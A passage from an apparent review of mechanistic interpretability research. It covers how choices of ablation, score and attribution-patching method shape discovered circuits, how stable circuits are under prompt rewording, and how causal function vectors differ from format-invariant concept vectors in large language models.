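Miller and colleagues tested circuit discovery on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the right circuit was known in advance. In one of them, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, which makes the connection seem necessary, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, which makes it seem unnecessary. Three search algorithms recovered the right circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same ablation as the search. Miller and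 colleagues conclude that the best circuit is undefined until the researcher specifies both the ablation and the score. They kept the scores that the original teams had chosen, so their experiments mainly support the point about ablation.

Even with a fixed score and ablation, a circuit can aim at different things. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs the task and for how closely it matches the full model. They give each goal its own measure:

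Performance recovery (CPR) = ∫ f(C_k) dk

Distance from the model (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is a circuit with at most a share k of the model's connections, f is its faithfulness as a share of the full model's logit difference, and k runs from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, while the ideal CMD is 0. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads might reach a faithfulness of 1.5. Its performance recovery would be three times that of a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5, but both are equally far from the full model.

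This distinction changes which methods look best on newer models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a method that keeps only connections with a consistent effect beat basic attribution patching on performance recovery, 1.22 to 1.00. But its distance from the model was much worse, 0.45 against 0.09. The test set had only 50 questions, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

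On the indirect object task in the same model, basic attribution patching and a variant with integrated gradients both had a distance of 0.01, but their performance recovery was 0.85 and 2.08, respectively. If faithfulness differs from 1 by only 0.01 on average, its average must be between 0.99 and 1.01. The benchmark must therefore have used different circuits for the two goals, even though the same method ranked the connections. The circuits for performance recovery probably contained the connections with the most positive effects, and the circuits for distance those with the largest effects of either sign.

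*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises *MIB*'s distance measure for penalising methods that correctly identify negative components, because including these components lowers the circuit's faithfulness. The criticism is fair for small circuits, which may include the negative components before they include enough of the positive ones. It is weaker for larger circuits, which need the negative components to match the full model.

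Both measures use logit difference, so "matching the model" means matching the gap between its logits for two tokens. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no score is perfect and that the choice of score helps define the task.

### Does agreement in rating mean agreement in finding?

Some evidence suggests that the choice of score matters little. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) rated circuits by KL and by how often their answers differed from the full model's, and the two measures were highly correlated in every experiment. On the indirect object task, the circuits found by *IBCircuit* (2026) did better on both logit difference and KL than those found by two older methods.

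But these results concern the rating of finished circuits. Two scores that agree on ratings can still find different circuits, because often many circuits tie. Méloux and colleagues used only one score per task for discovery, but tried seven variants of the search method on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. On the greater-than task, five of the resulting circuits had the same error rate (20%) and the same KL, but their overlap with a reference circuit (the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit) ranged from 9% to 57%.

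Five circuits also tied on the indirect object task, but they had at most 12 connections each and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. This tie may only mean that all five were about equally bad. The tie on the greater-than task is more informative, because those circuits gave the model's answer 80% of the time.

Circuits can tie even when they pass stricter tests. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one node performs the task while two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. The first node alone and all three nodes together both count as faithful, complete and minimal by the definitions used for the indirect object circuit, so no score based on these definitions can rank one above the other.

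Finding a circuit can also require a more numerically precise score than rating one. A rating measures the combined effect of everything outside the circuit, whereas a search may have to rank tens of thousands of connections, most with tiny effects. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, rounding errors in KL barely changed this ranking at the software's default precision. But *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* found that in a common 16-bit number format, only 85% of the true top 1,000 connections stayed in the top 1,000. Computing KL directly from the logits raised this to 98%. Some apparent disagreements between KL and other scores could therefore be due to numerical errors.

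There is less evidence from searches that changed the score itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* repeated its experiments with KL and found no qualitative difference from its results with logit and probability differences. But those experiments measured how much circuits vary, and two scores can produce similar amounts of variation while selecting different connections. KL also became infinite in Pythia-160M because rounding turned some probabilities into exact zeros.

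Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, found important heads without computing gradients. They ran the two candidate answers through the model on their own, took the difference between the resulting vectors, and measured how well each head's output aligned with it. On the indirect object task, this picked out the same critical heads in layers 9 to 11 as a gradient-based method. Quite different methods can therefore agree, but this one still depends on a contrast between two answer tokens, much like logit difference.

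Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most relevant comparison on newer models in *Weight Patching*. They studied Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, pairing each base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copied components from the trained version into the base model and measured whether this restored the trained behaviour. For components in the later layers, they used both KL and an internal measure, the projection of the model's activations onto a direction that represents the instruction. The two measures gave qualitatively similar patterns.

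Changing the intervention had a larger effect. On a task that required writing in capital letters, Sun and colleagues used the same internal measure to compare copying activations with copying weights. Copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in the early layers, and the two sets overlapped little.

The similarity between KL and the internal measure is evidence that a token-based score can agree with one that isn't based on tokens. But the comparison covers only the later layers, which are closest to the output. For earlier layers, Sun and colleagues used only the internal measure, because they considered token-level scores too narrow to show whether the model had taken up the instruction. The tasks also favoured agreement, because they included writing in capitals, avoiding commas and putting text in quotation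 marks, which are behaviours defined by the tokens the model produces.

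## Does rewording the prompt change the circuit?

The comparisons so far mostly kept the prompts fixed and changed the score, but a researcher can also keep the score fixed and reword the prompts. If a model has a single mechanism for identifying who receives a gift, the circuit should be about the same for "John gave a book to" and "John decided to give a book to". If the circuit changes completely, it probably describes how the model handles one sentence rather than the task in general.

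Rewording a prompt can also change the words of the answer, which makes circuits harder to compare. A model might answer "No" to "Is Chicago in Canada?" but "False" to "True or false: Chicago is in Canada". If the score is "No" minus "Yes", these prompts could give different circuits even if the model worked out the answer in the same way. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem because their answers are names, verb forms, years or option letters. For the same reason, we can't learn from them what happens when an answer can take many forms.

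### How attribution patching scores a connection

Most of these experiments use edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient method of Syed and colleagues, or a refinement of it. An edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP into a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama 3.2 1B has 386,713, so patching them one at a time is slow. Wu and Barez (2026) report in *Query Circuits* that doing so took about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient methods took less than ten seconds.

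EAP estimates all the effects at once. The researcher runs the clean and the corrupted prompt and records the value that each connection carries. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the target score with respect to that value. The estimated effect of patching a connection is the change in its value between the two prompts multiplied by the gradient. The researcher averages these estimates over all prompts and keeps the connections whose averages are largest in absolute value.

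A single gradient can be inaccurate for a change as large as the one from a corrupted prompt to a clean one. EAP-IG, the variant with integrated gradients, therefore moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps and averages the gradients along the way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a refinement, CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the connection's value during that step.

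EAP = [a(K) − a(0)] × g(K)

EAP-IG = [a(K) − a(0)] × [g(0) + … + g(K−1)] / K

CEAP = g(0) × [a(1) − a(0)] + … + g(K−1) × [a(K) − a(K−1)]

Here a(0) is the value on the corrupted prompt and a(K) is the value on the clean one. An example adapted from a counterexample in the same paper shows how the methods can disagree. Connections A and B contribute separately to the score, and the input moves in three steps.

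| | Connection A | Connection B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value at each step | 1, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the score | 2 | 3 |
| EAP | 5 | 3 |
| EAP-IG | 3.3 | 3 |
| CEAP | 2 | 3 |

A's value changes most during the second step, when changing A doesn't affect the score. EAP and EAP-IG still credit A for that change, so they rank it above B. CEAP gets both effects right here, but in a real model the contributions of different connections also interact, and none of the three methods fully accounts for that.

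### How much two circuits overlap

These studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 100 connections each share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. If they share 50, it is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random circuits of 1,000 connections each in GPT-2 small would share about 31, for an index of 0.016, so even an index of 0.3 is far above chance.

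Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share 89% of their connections.

The index is hard to interpret for very small circuits. If two circuits have seven connections each and share five, the index is only 0.56. It also counts all connections equally, so two circuits can have a low overlap because they differ in many unimportant connections that barely met the threshold for inclusion.

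### Rewording compared with resampling

Two circuits for the same task will differ somewhat even if the wording stays the same, because each comes from a limited sample of prompts. Only the difference beyond that is due to rewording.

Méloux and colleagues measured both kinds of difference with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version. In the bootstrap test, they resampled the existing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets of the same kind and, in a separate test, replaced the prompts with paraphrases. The table gives the average overlap for each combination of model and task that has all three figures.

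| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

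The paper's own average overlaps are 0.56 for bootstrap, 0.79 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for rewording. The first two also include subject-verb agreement, which had no paraphrases. GPT-2 small had an overlap of 1.00 on that task, but its circuit seems to have had only one connection.

Rewording changed the circuits much less than bootstrapping did, but bootstrapping is a doubtful baseline here. It is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples, so the first two columns should be similar, but they are far apart. The circuits also differed in quality. On the indirect object task in the Instruct model, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, compared with 22% for fresh datasets and 18% for reworded prompts. The bootstrap runs probably started from a different set of prompts and produced much smaller circuits.

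Fresh datasets are the better baseline, and rewording gave a similar or higher overlap than they did in four of the five cases. The overlap dropped clearly only for Llama 3.2 1B on the greater-than task, from 0.74 to 0.64. These results give little reason to think that wording matters more than the choice of sample.

However, each of these circuits comes from scores averaged over a dataset. If a dataset contains many wordings, two averages can agree even if the model uses different connections for different wordings.

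### Different sentence templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* avoids this problem by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. It studies GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used. For each task, it takes 1,000 prompts built from various templates, scores the connections with CEAP and compares the circuits in pairs. In general, the circuits are just large enough that their average faithfulness differs from 1 by less than 0.2.

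The templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Noise in the method can't easily explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

But many of these templates are not paraphrases of each other. One prompt reads "The senators like to watch television shows and", and another reads "The teachers the parent". In the first, the next verb has to agree with "senators", near the start, so attention has to carry the noun's number forward to the last word. In the second, the verb has to agree with "parent", which is already the last word. A model probably uses different connections for the two prompts, and this difference in sentence structure may explain why the templates fall into two groups.

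The paper also tests whether the circuit for one of these prompts works on the other. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones. The two circuits have 712 and 754 connections, with an overlap of 0.13.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
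| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The −0.22 shows that the circuit failed to transfer. The paper interprets it as evidence that the circuit reverses the model's behaviour, but a simpler explanation is that the circuit carried no useful information. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form, so even an uninformative circuit would get a negative score. Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well, with the borrowed circuit keeping almost three quarters of the full model's score.

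The indirect object task uses templates that are closer to real rewordings, such as "went to the [place]" and "had a lot of fun at the [place]". The circuits again depended on the template. But in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 connections, almost a fifth of the total, missed the 0.2 target for faithfulness, so they are less reliable evidence of how the model does the task.

The paper's experiments on small models trained to write code show more clearly how much the circuits overlap. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and in the other, it has to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". In an ordinary (dense) model, different templates used different circuits, but these circuits had a lot in common. Their average overlap was 0.37 on the first task and 0.39 on the second. Circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.37 share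 about 54% of their connections. Random circuits of the same size (about 5% of all connections) would have an overlap of only 0.03.

Models with fewer nonzero weights might have to use one circuit for all templates. Cutting the number of nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap between circuits for different templates from 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 for "else" and "elif". But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have reused the same components for unrelated purposes.

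From these results, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that no one can find a circuit that explains a task in all its wordings, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. The conference abstract calls finding such a circuit impossible, while the full paper says it may be unattainable. The full paper's version is easier to defend, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't require an unlimited number of circuits. The paper's thirty agreement templates formed only two broad groups in GPT-2 small, so a researcher could perhaps describe the circuit for each group and work out which prompts belong to it.

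### Borrowing a circuit from another wording

Wu and Barez found that a circuit from one prompt can sometimes explain the model's answer to another prompt better than that prompt's own circuit. In one indirect object example, EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit for the original prompt in GPT-2 small. Running it on other prompts from the dataset produced small circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour on the original prompt.

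They turned this into a search method. For each question, they write up to nine paraphrases, compute connection scores separately for the original and every paraphrase, and build a circuit from each set of scores. They then test all the circuits on the original question and keep the best one. To rate a circuit C, they use

Closeness = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(M′)|, 1)

where m(M) is the full model's score on the question and m(M′) its score on the corrupted version. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model exactly. They prefer this to the usual faithfulness ratio, which a small gap between the clean and corrupted scores can distort. One circuit had a faithfulness of 2.15 but a closeness of 0.

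On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this search found circuits in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that had an average closeness of 0.6 with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total. Given only the original question, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 connections to do as well. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases by rewording the question and keeping the answer options the same, so this result concerns real prompt rewording. On the indirect object task, the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, with different names and often a different template.

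Part of the improvement comes from having ten attempts. Wu and Barez select the best circuit using the same question they use to report its closeness, and a circuit can match a single number by luck. They also tried adding random noise to the original scores and randomly replacing some of the connections. Both methods found small faithful circuits for astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. Choosing the best of ten completely random circuits did not help until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections.

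Other results suggest that the successful circuits were not found by chance alone. For one indirect object prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 connections each: one from the original prompt, five from its "paraphrases" and one from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 connections, whereas random circuits of this size would almost never share even one. Another 23 connections appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, so EAP-IG probably missed them there. Overall, the circuits had an average overlap of about 0.3.

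They also took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias and removed gender-related features from the best and the worst of ten circuits. The bias, measured as a difference in logits, fell by 0.81 with the best circuits and by 0.23 with the worst. The closeness score therefore gives some indication of which circuits are useful for changing the model's behaviour.

Wu and Barez attribute the original failure to noisy gradients and to EAP-IG scoring each connection separately, although connections work in combination. If they are right, the method can find different circuits for two wordings even when the model processes both in the same way. But averaging the scores over all the paraphrases, an obvious way to reduce noise, did no better than using the original question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the scores of connections that matter only for the original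 wording, which would mean that the model does process the wordings somewhat differently.

### Looking for what paraphrases share

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding components that matter consistently across paraphrases. The method takes several examples of a task, computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases of each example, then averages the gradients for each example. Averaging over M paraphrases shrinks the variation due to wording roughly in proportion to 1/√M.

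The method then groups the attention heads and the MLP weight matrices by layer. In each group, it uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size. A component's importance is the product of how well the gradients in its group agree across examples and how much of the main directions lies in the component's own weights, with the second factor adjusted for the component's size.

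Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It performed about as well as the EAP methods, or better, and didn't need corrupted prompts to find the components. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit.

This result does not contradict the claim that different templates use different circuits, because Zhang and colleagues average over paraphrases before ranking. Their method would produce a single ranking even if the model handled every paraphrase differently. A head that matters for half of the paraphrases would get a middling score, and the ranking would not show which half.

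The methods also describe circuits at different levels of detail. In GPT-2 small, the spectral method ranks 168 components (144 heads and 24 MLP matrices), while CEAP ranks 32,491 connections. The circuits for two wordings of a prompt can contain the same heads but have almost no connections in common. For example, suppose heads A and B feed into heads C and D. If the model uses the connections A to C and B to D with one wording, and A to D and B to C with another, the two circuits share all four heads but no connections.

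To show a real conflict, researchers would need to run a different experiment: find circuits from separate sets of paraphrases, compare the circuits' connections, and test each circuit on the other set. The spectral method aims for consistency only across rewordings of the prompt, since its loss still depends on particular answer tokens.

### Several mechanisms, a noisy method or many valid circuits

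Circuits can differ between wordings because the model uses several mechanisms, because the method is noisy, or because many circuits fit the model's behaviour equally well. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Exact measurements and more data | Testing a circuit on the other wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses several mechanisms | The difference remains | The circuit fails |
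| The method is noisy | The difference shrinks | The circuit can work, depending on how accurate it is |
| Many circuits fit equally well | The difference can remain | The circuit can work |

Méloux and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of noise. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of removing each connection and compared it with the EAP estimate. Across prompts, the standard deviation of the exact effects was about half the mean, while that of the EAP estimates often exceeded the mean. EAP therefore adds a lot of variation to the real variation between prompts.

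To test CEAP, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from each template and compared the resulting circuits. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more. Since both methods were run on the same prompts and models, some of the earlier instability must have come from the method. But CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

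One mechanism can be stronger on some prompts than on others, so the variation in the exact effects doesn't prove that the model switches between mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that when the model responds more strongly to a change in the prompt, the most important connections account for most of the increase. The scores of individual connections can therefore vary a lot while the circuit stays the same.

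Showing that many circuits fit equally well is harder. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem, called non-identifiability, from ordinary instability. Even unlimited data can't single out a circuit that is not identifiable. The circuit in Niels and Iván's toy model is not identifiable, because two nodes that cancel each other out can be included or left out without affecting the result. The evidence from real models is less clear. Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps between bootstrap circuits in GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around more than one value. This could mean that there are several valid circuits, or only that a few connections were close to the cutoff.

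The best evidence for several mechanisms comes from the agreement task, where circuits were similar within each group of templates and almost entirely different between groups, but the sentences in that task differ in structure. For paraphrases that keep the meaning, circuits from reworded questions often worked on the original, which points more towards noise or several valid circuits. Wu and Barez's circuits also suggest an intermediate explanation, in which a small core of connections is stable and the rest depends on the prompt and the method.

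Some newer methods try to isolate a stable core of the circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies many cutoffs and other settings to one set of attribution scores and keeps only the connections that survive all of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly runs a discovery method on random parts of the dataset to obtain provable guarantees of stability. A researcher could similarly keep only the connections that recur across paraphrases. This would remove much of the noise, but also any connection that the model really uses for only some wordings.

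## Are the components that cause an answer the ones that encode its meaning?

Researchers can also search for components that ignore wording by comparing each component's outputs when the same task appears in different formats. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did this for attention heads and compared the results with activation patching. The heads with the most consistent outputs across formats were almost entirely different from the heads that most raised the probability of the right answer.

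### Function vectors

The comparison builds on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the model should continue with "dirty". The paper found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task to the end of the prompt. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector. Adding the antonym vector to the residual stream makes the model produce antonyms even without examples in the prompt.

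Across six tasks, function vectors raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on prompts without examples from 8% to 84%. In GPT-J, they also raised accuracy from 6% to 40% with 20 other prompt templates, and they worked in ordinary sentences such as 'The word "x" means'. These results made it plausible that a function vector represents the task itself, whatever the prompt looks like, although the 20 templates differed only in their prefixes and separators.

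### Two rules for choosing heads

Opiełka and colleagues changed the format more drastically. They used seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions with a letter as the answer. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

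The first rule is a form of activation patching. In a corrupted prompt, the examples don't match ("house → cold, eagle → small"), so the model can't infer the task. The researchers replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts and record how much the probability of the expected token y rises. For head h and corrupted prompt p, the causal indirect effect is

CIE(h, p) = P(y | p, h patched) − P(y | p)

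The average indirect effect, AIE(h), is the mean of this quantity over the corrupted prompts in each dataset and then over all datasets:

AIE(h) = (1/|D|) Σ_d (1/|P_d|) Σ_p CIE(h, p)

Here D is the set of datasets, each covering one relation in one format, and P_d is the set of corrupted prompts in dataset d. The heads with the highest AIE make up the function vector.

The second rule is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience. The researchers record a head's output on every prompt and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. They then check whether the similar pairs are the ones that share a concept:

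RSA(h) = ρ(S_h, M)

S_h(i, j) is the similarity between the head's outputs on prompts i and j. M(i, j) is 1 if the two prompts illustrate the same concept, even if their formats differ, and 0 otherwise. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of prompts.

Suppose four prompts ask for an antonym or a plural, each in open-ended and multiple-choice form. If a head's outputs have a similarity of 0.9 for the two pairs that share a concept and 0.1 for the other four pairs, its RSA score is 1. If the two pairs that share a format have the 0.9 similarity instead, the score is −0.5. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

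AIE is a token-exact score because it depends on the probability of one token. RSA doesn't use the model's answer. It also covers rewording of both the prompt and the expected answer, because changing the format changes both. For example, the opposite of "hot" can be "cold", "froid" or the letter of an option.

### How far the two sets of heads overlap

The table shows how many heads appear near the top of both rankings. The last column gives the overlap expected in the top 100 if the rankings were unrelated, which is 100² divided by the model's number of heads.

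| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the strongest causal effects clearly differ from those that encode the concept most consistently, although both kinds lie in similar layers. But the top 100 heads of each kind overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance, so a head with a causal effect is more likely than average to encode the concept consistently.

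In Llama 3.1 70B, a concept's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts (their cosine similarity was close to zero). Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they kept some information about the format. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters, so the difference between letters and words can't fully explain that grouping.

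One objection is that patching within a single format favours heads specific to that format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the work, computed the patching effects for antonyms in English alone and then in three formats together. The two lists of the top 100 heads overlapped by 89%. For the 2026 paper, they also patched activations from one format into another, in all six directions. In each direction, the top five heads included one to four of the top five function vector heads and none of the top five concept vector heads.

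This check is weaker when the patched prompt is multiple choice, because no head then raised the probability of the answer by more than 0.02. The check also changed only where the activations came from. In every patching direction, the researchers still scored the output by the probability of one expected token.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects, so a model may be able to use one in place of the other. For example, patching a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into an open-ended English prompt raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.23.

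### Steering the model towards an antonym

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether adding each vector could change the model's answer. Their prompts contained three antonym pairs, then two English–French translation pairs, then a new word. Models tend to translate the new word, and the researchers aimed to steer them back to antonyms. When the word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens that gained the most probability after steering.

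| Vector | Source prompts | Largest gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Function | English | "sweet" 56, "fresh" 16, "bland" 6 |
| Function | French | "su" 31, "dou" 27, "frais" 5, "fade" 5 |
| Function | Multiple choice | opening bracket 53, "A" 1 |
| Concept | English | "sweet" 49, "fresh" 8, "bland" 3 |
| Concept | French | "sweet" 54, "fresh" 9, "bland" 3 |
| Concept | Multiple choice | "sweet" 35, "fresh" 12, "bland" 4 |

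The other words followed a similar pattern. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from English open-ended prompts, the same format as the test. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects, but these changed less with the source format. The KL divergence between the model's predictions after steering with vectors from different formats was also lower for concept vectors. This comparison somewhat favours weak vectors, since vectors that did nothing would give a divergence of zero. In the "salty" example, however, the concept vectors were both strong and consistent.

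The French function vector shows how much the conclusion depends on the score. Its top tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. If the score is the probability of "sweet", the vector seems to fail. If the score counts opposites of "salty" in either language, the French tokens in the table gain 68 points in total, compared with 66 for the English tokens under the French concept vector. The function vector conveys the relation but also changes the language. Whether changing the language is an error depends on the purpose, though the antonym examples in the prompt had English answers. The multiple-choice function vector fails on either score because it promotes an opening bracket, which is not an opposite of "salty".

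In another test, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms when the examples in the prompt were in Spanish. This suggests that the vectors represent "antonym" and the prompt determines the language.

Concept vectors had hardly any effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the vectors can strengthen a task that is already in the prompt but can't introduce one. This could also explain why patching misses the concept heads, since the corrupted prompts contain no consistent task to strengthen.

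Removing heads is a different test because it starts from a prompt that works. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models on a task that involved completing patterns such as AAABAAA with B. In all 17 models, removing heads in order of their concept score reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. On average, the extra loss peaked at 20.7 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for heads ranked by their patching effect. The concept ranking therefore picks out heads that matter, though fewer of the most important ones. However, the 20.7-point loss came only after removing almost a fifth of all heads, a set large enough to include many function vector heads too.

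### Separating the score from the causal test

The title *Causality ≠ Invariance* describes the result accurately, but the result doesn't show how a token-exact score affects a circuit, because the two rules differ in two respects. AIE measures a causal effect on a particular token, while RSA measures a correlation with a concept. The two rules might select different heads because one is causal, because one is token-exact, or both. A full comparison would need four rules, with a causal and a correlational measure for both the token and the concept.

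| | Tied to exact tokens | Tied to meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Patching effect on the expected token (AIE) | Patching effect on the probability of a meaning class |
| Correlational | RSA for prompts with the same answer token | RSA for prompts with the same concept |

Opiełka and colleagues used the top left and bottom right rules. The top right rule would need no new runs of the model. A researcher could keep the same corrupted prompts and patches, list the acceptable answers to each question, and add up their probabilities. For "salty", the list might include "sweet", "fresh" and "bland". If concept heads then moved up the ranking, the token-exact score would explain part of the original difference. If the ranking stayed about the same, the difference would come mostly from comparing a causal rule with a correlational one. Scoring two separate samples of prompts with the expected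 token would show how much the ranking varies by chance.

The bottom left rule requires prompts whose answers recur across concepts. For example, "large" is the answer both to a prompt asking for a synonym of "big" and to one asking for an antonym of "small". A head that encodes the answer token should produce similar outputs on both prompts, while a head that encodes the relation should not.

A causal test with a meaning-class score is practical, at least for single words. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), a study of how models translate words, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues scored a concept by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the words for it in a given language. For example, "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as French for "shop". They then replaced the model's representation of the word to be translated with an average of its representations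 in five languages. Llama 2 7B still produced the right concept in Chinese, with a higher probability than when the representation came from one language. A representation that is largely independent of language can therefore cause the answer. But Dumas and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, so their results don't show which heads are responsible for this effect, and they didn't compare the class score with a single-token score.

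### Causal tests for an abstract variable

Researchers can also choose prompts that make a causal test target something abstract. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words that follow one of two rules. Under ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The model sees two complete examples and must finish a third. The prompts below are shortened to one example each.

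| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "dog tree dog, cup rain" | ABA | "cup" |
| Abstract source: "tree dog dog, rain cup" | ABB | "cup" |
| Token source: "dog tree dog, rain cup" | ABA | "rain" |

The researchers copy a head's output from one of the source prompts into the original prompt and check whether the model now favours "rain". In abstract causal mediation, the source prompt has a different rule but the same answer, "cup". Copying the output of a head that carries the answer word would therefore leave the answer unchanged, while copying from a head that carries the rule "repeat the second word" would change it to "rain", the second word in the original prompt. In token causal mediation, both prompts have the same rule, so only a head that carries the answer word should change the answer.

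Both tests use the same score, where z is a logit in the original run and z* the same logit after patching:

s = [z*(rain) − z*(cup)] − [z(rain) − z(cup)]

The score is a change in an ordinary logit difference, so it is token-exact, but the pair of prompts determines whether a high value suggests an abstract variable or a particular word. Averaging over different sets of words makes the result less likely to depend on particular tokens.

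The two tests found largely separate sets of heads. Abstract mediation identified heads in the early layers that compute which role each word plays ("symbol abstraction heads") and heads in the middle layers that predict the next role ("symbolic induction heads"). Token mediation identified later heads that retrieve the word for the predicted role ("retrieval heads"). Ablating the top heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to near zero. When Yang and colleagues applied RSA to these heads, the outputs of the first two types grouped mainly by role, with some trace of the particular words, while those of the retrieval heads grouped by word. A head can therefore help cause the answer even when its output is largely invariant to the particular words.

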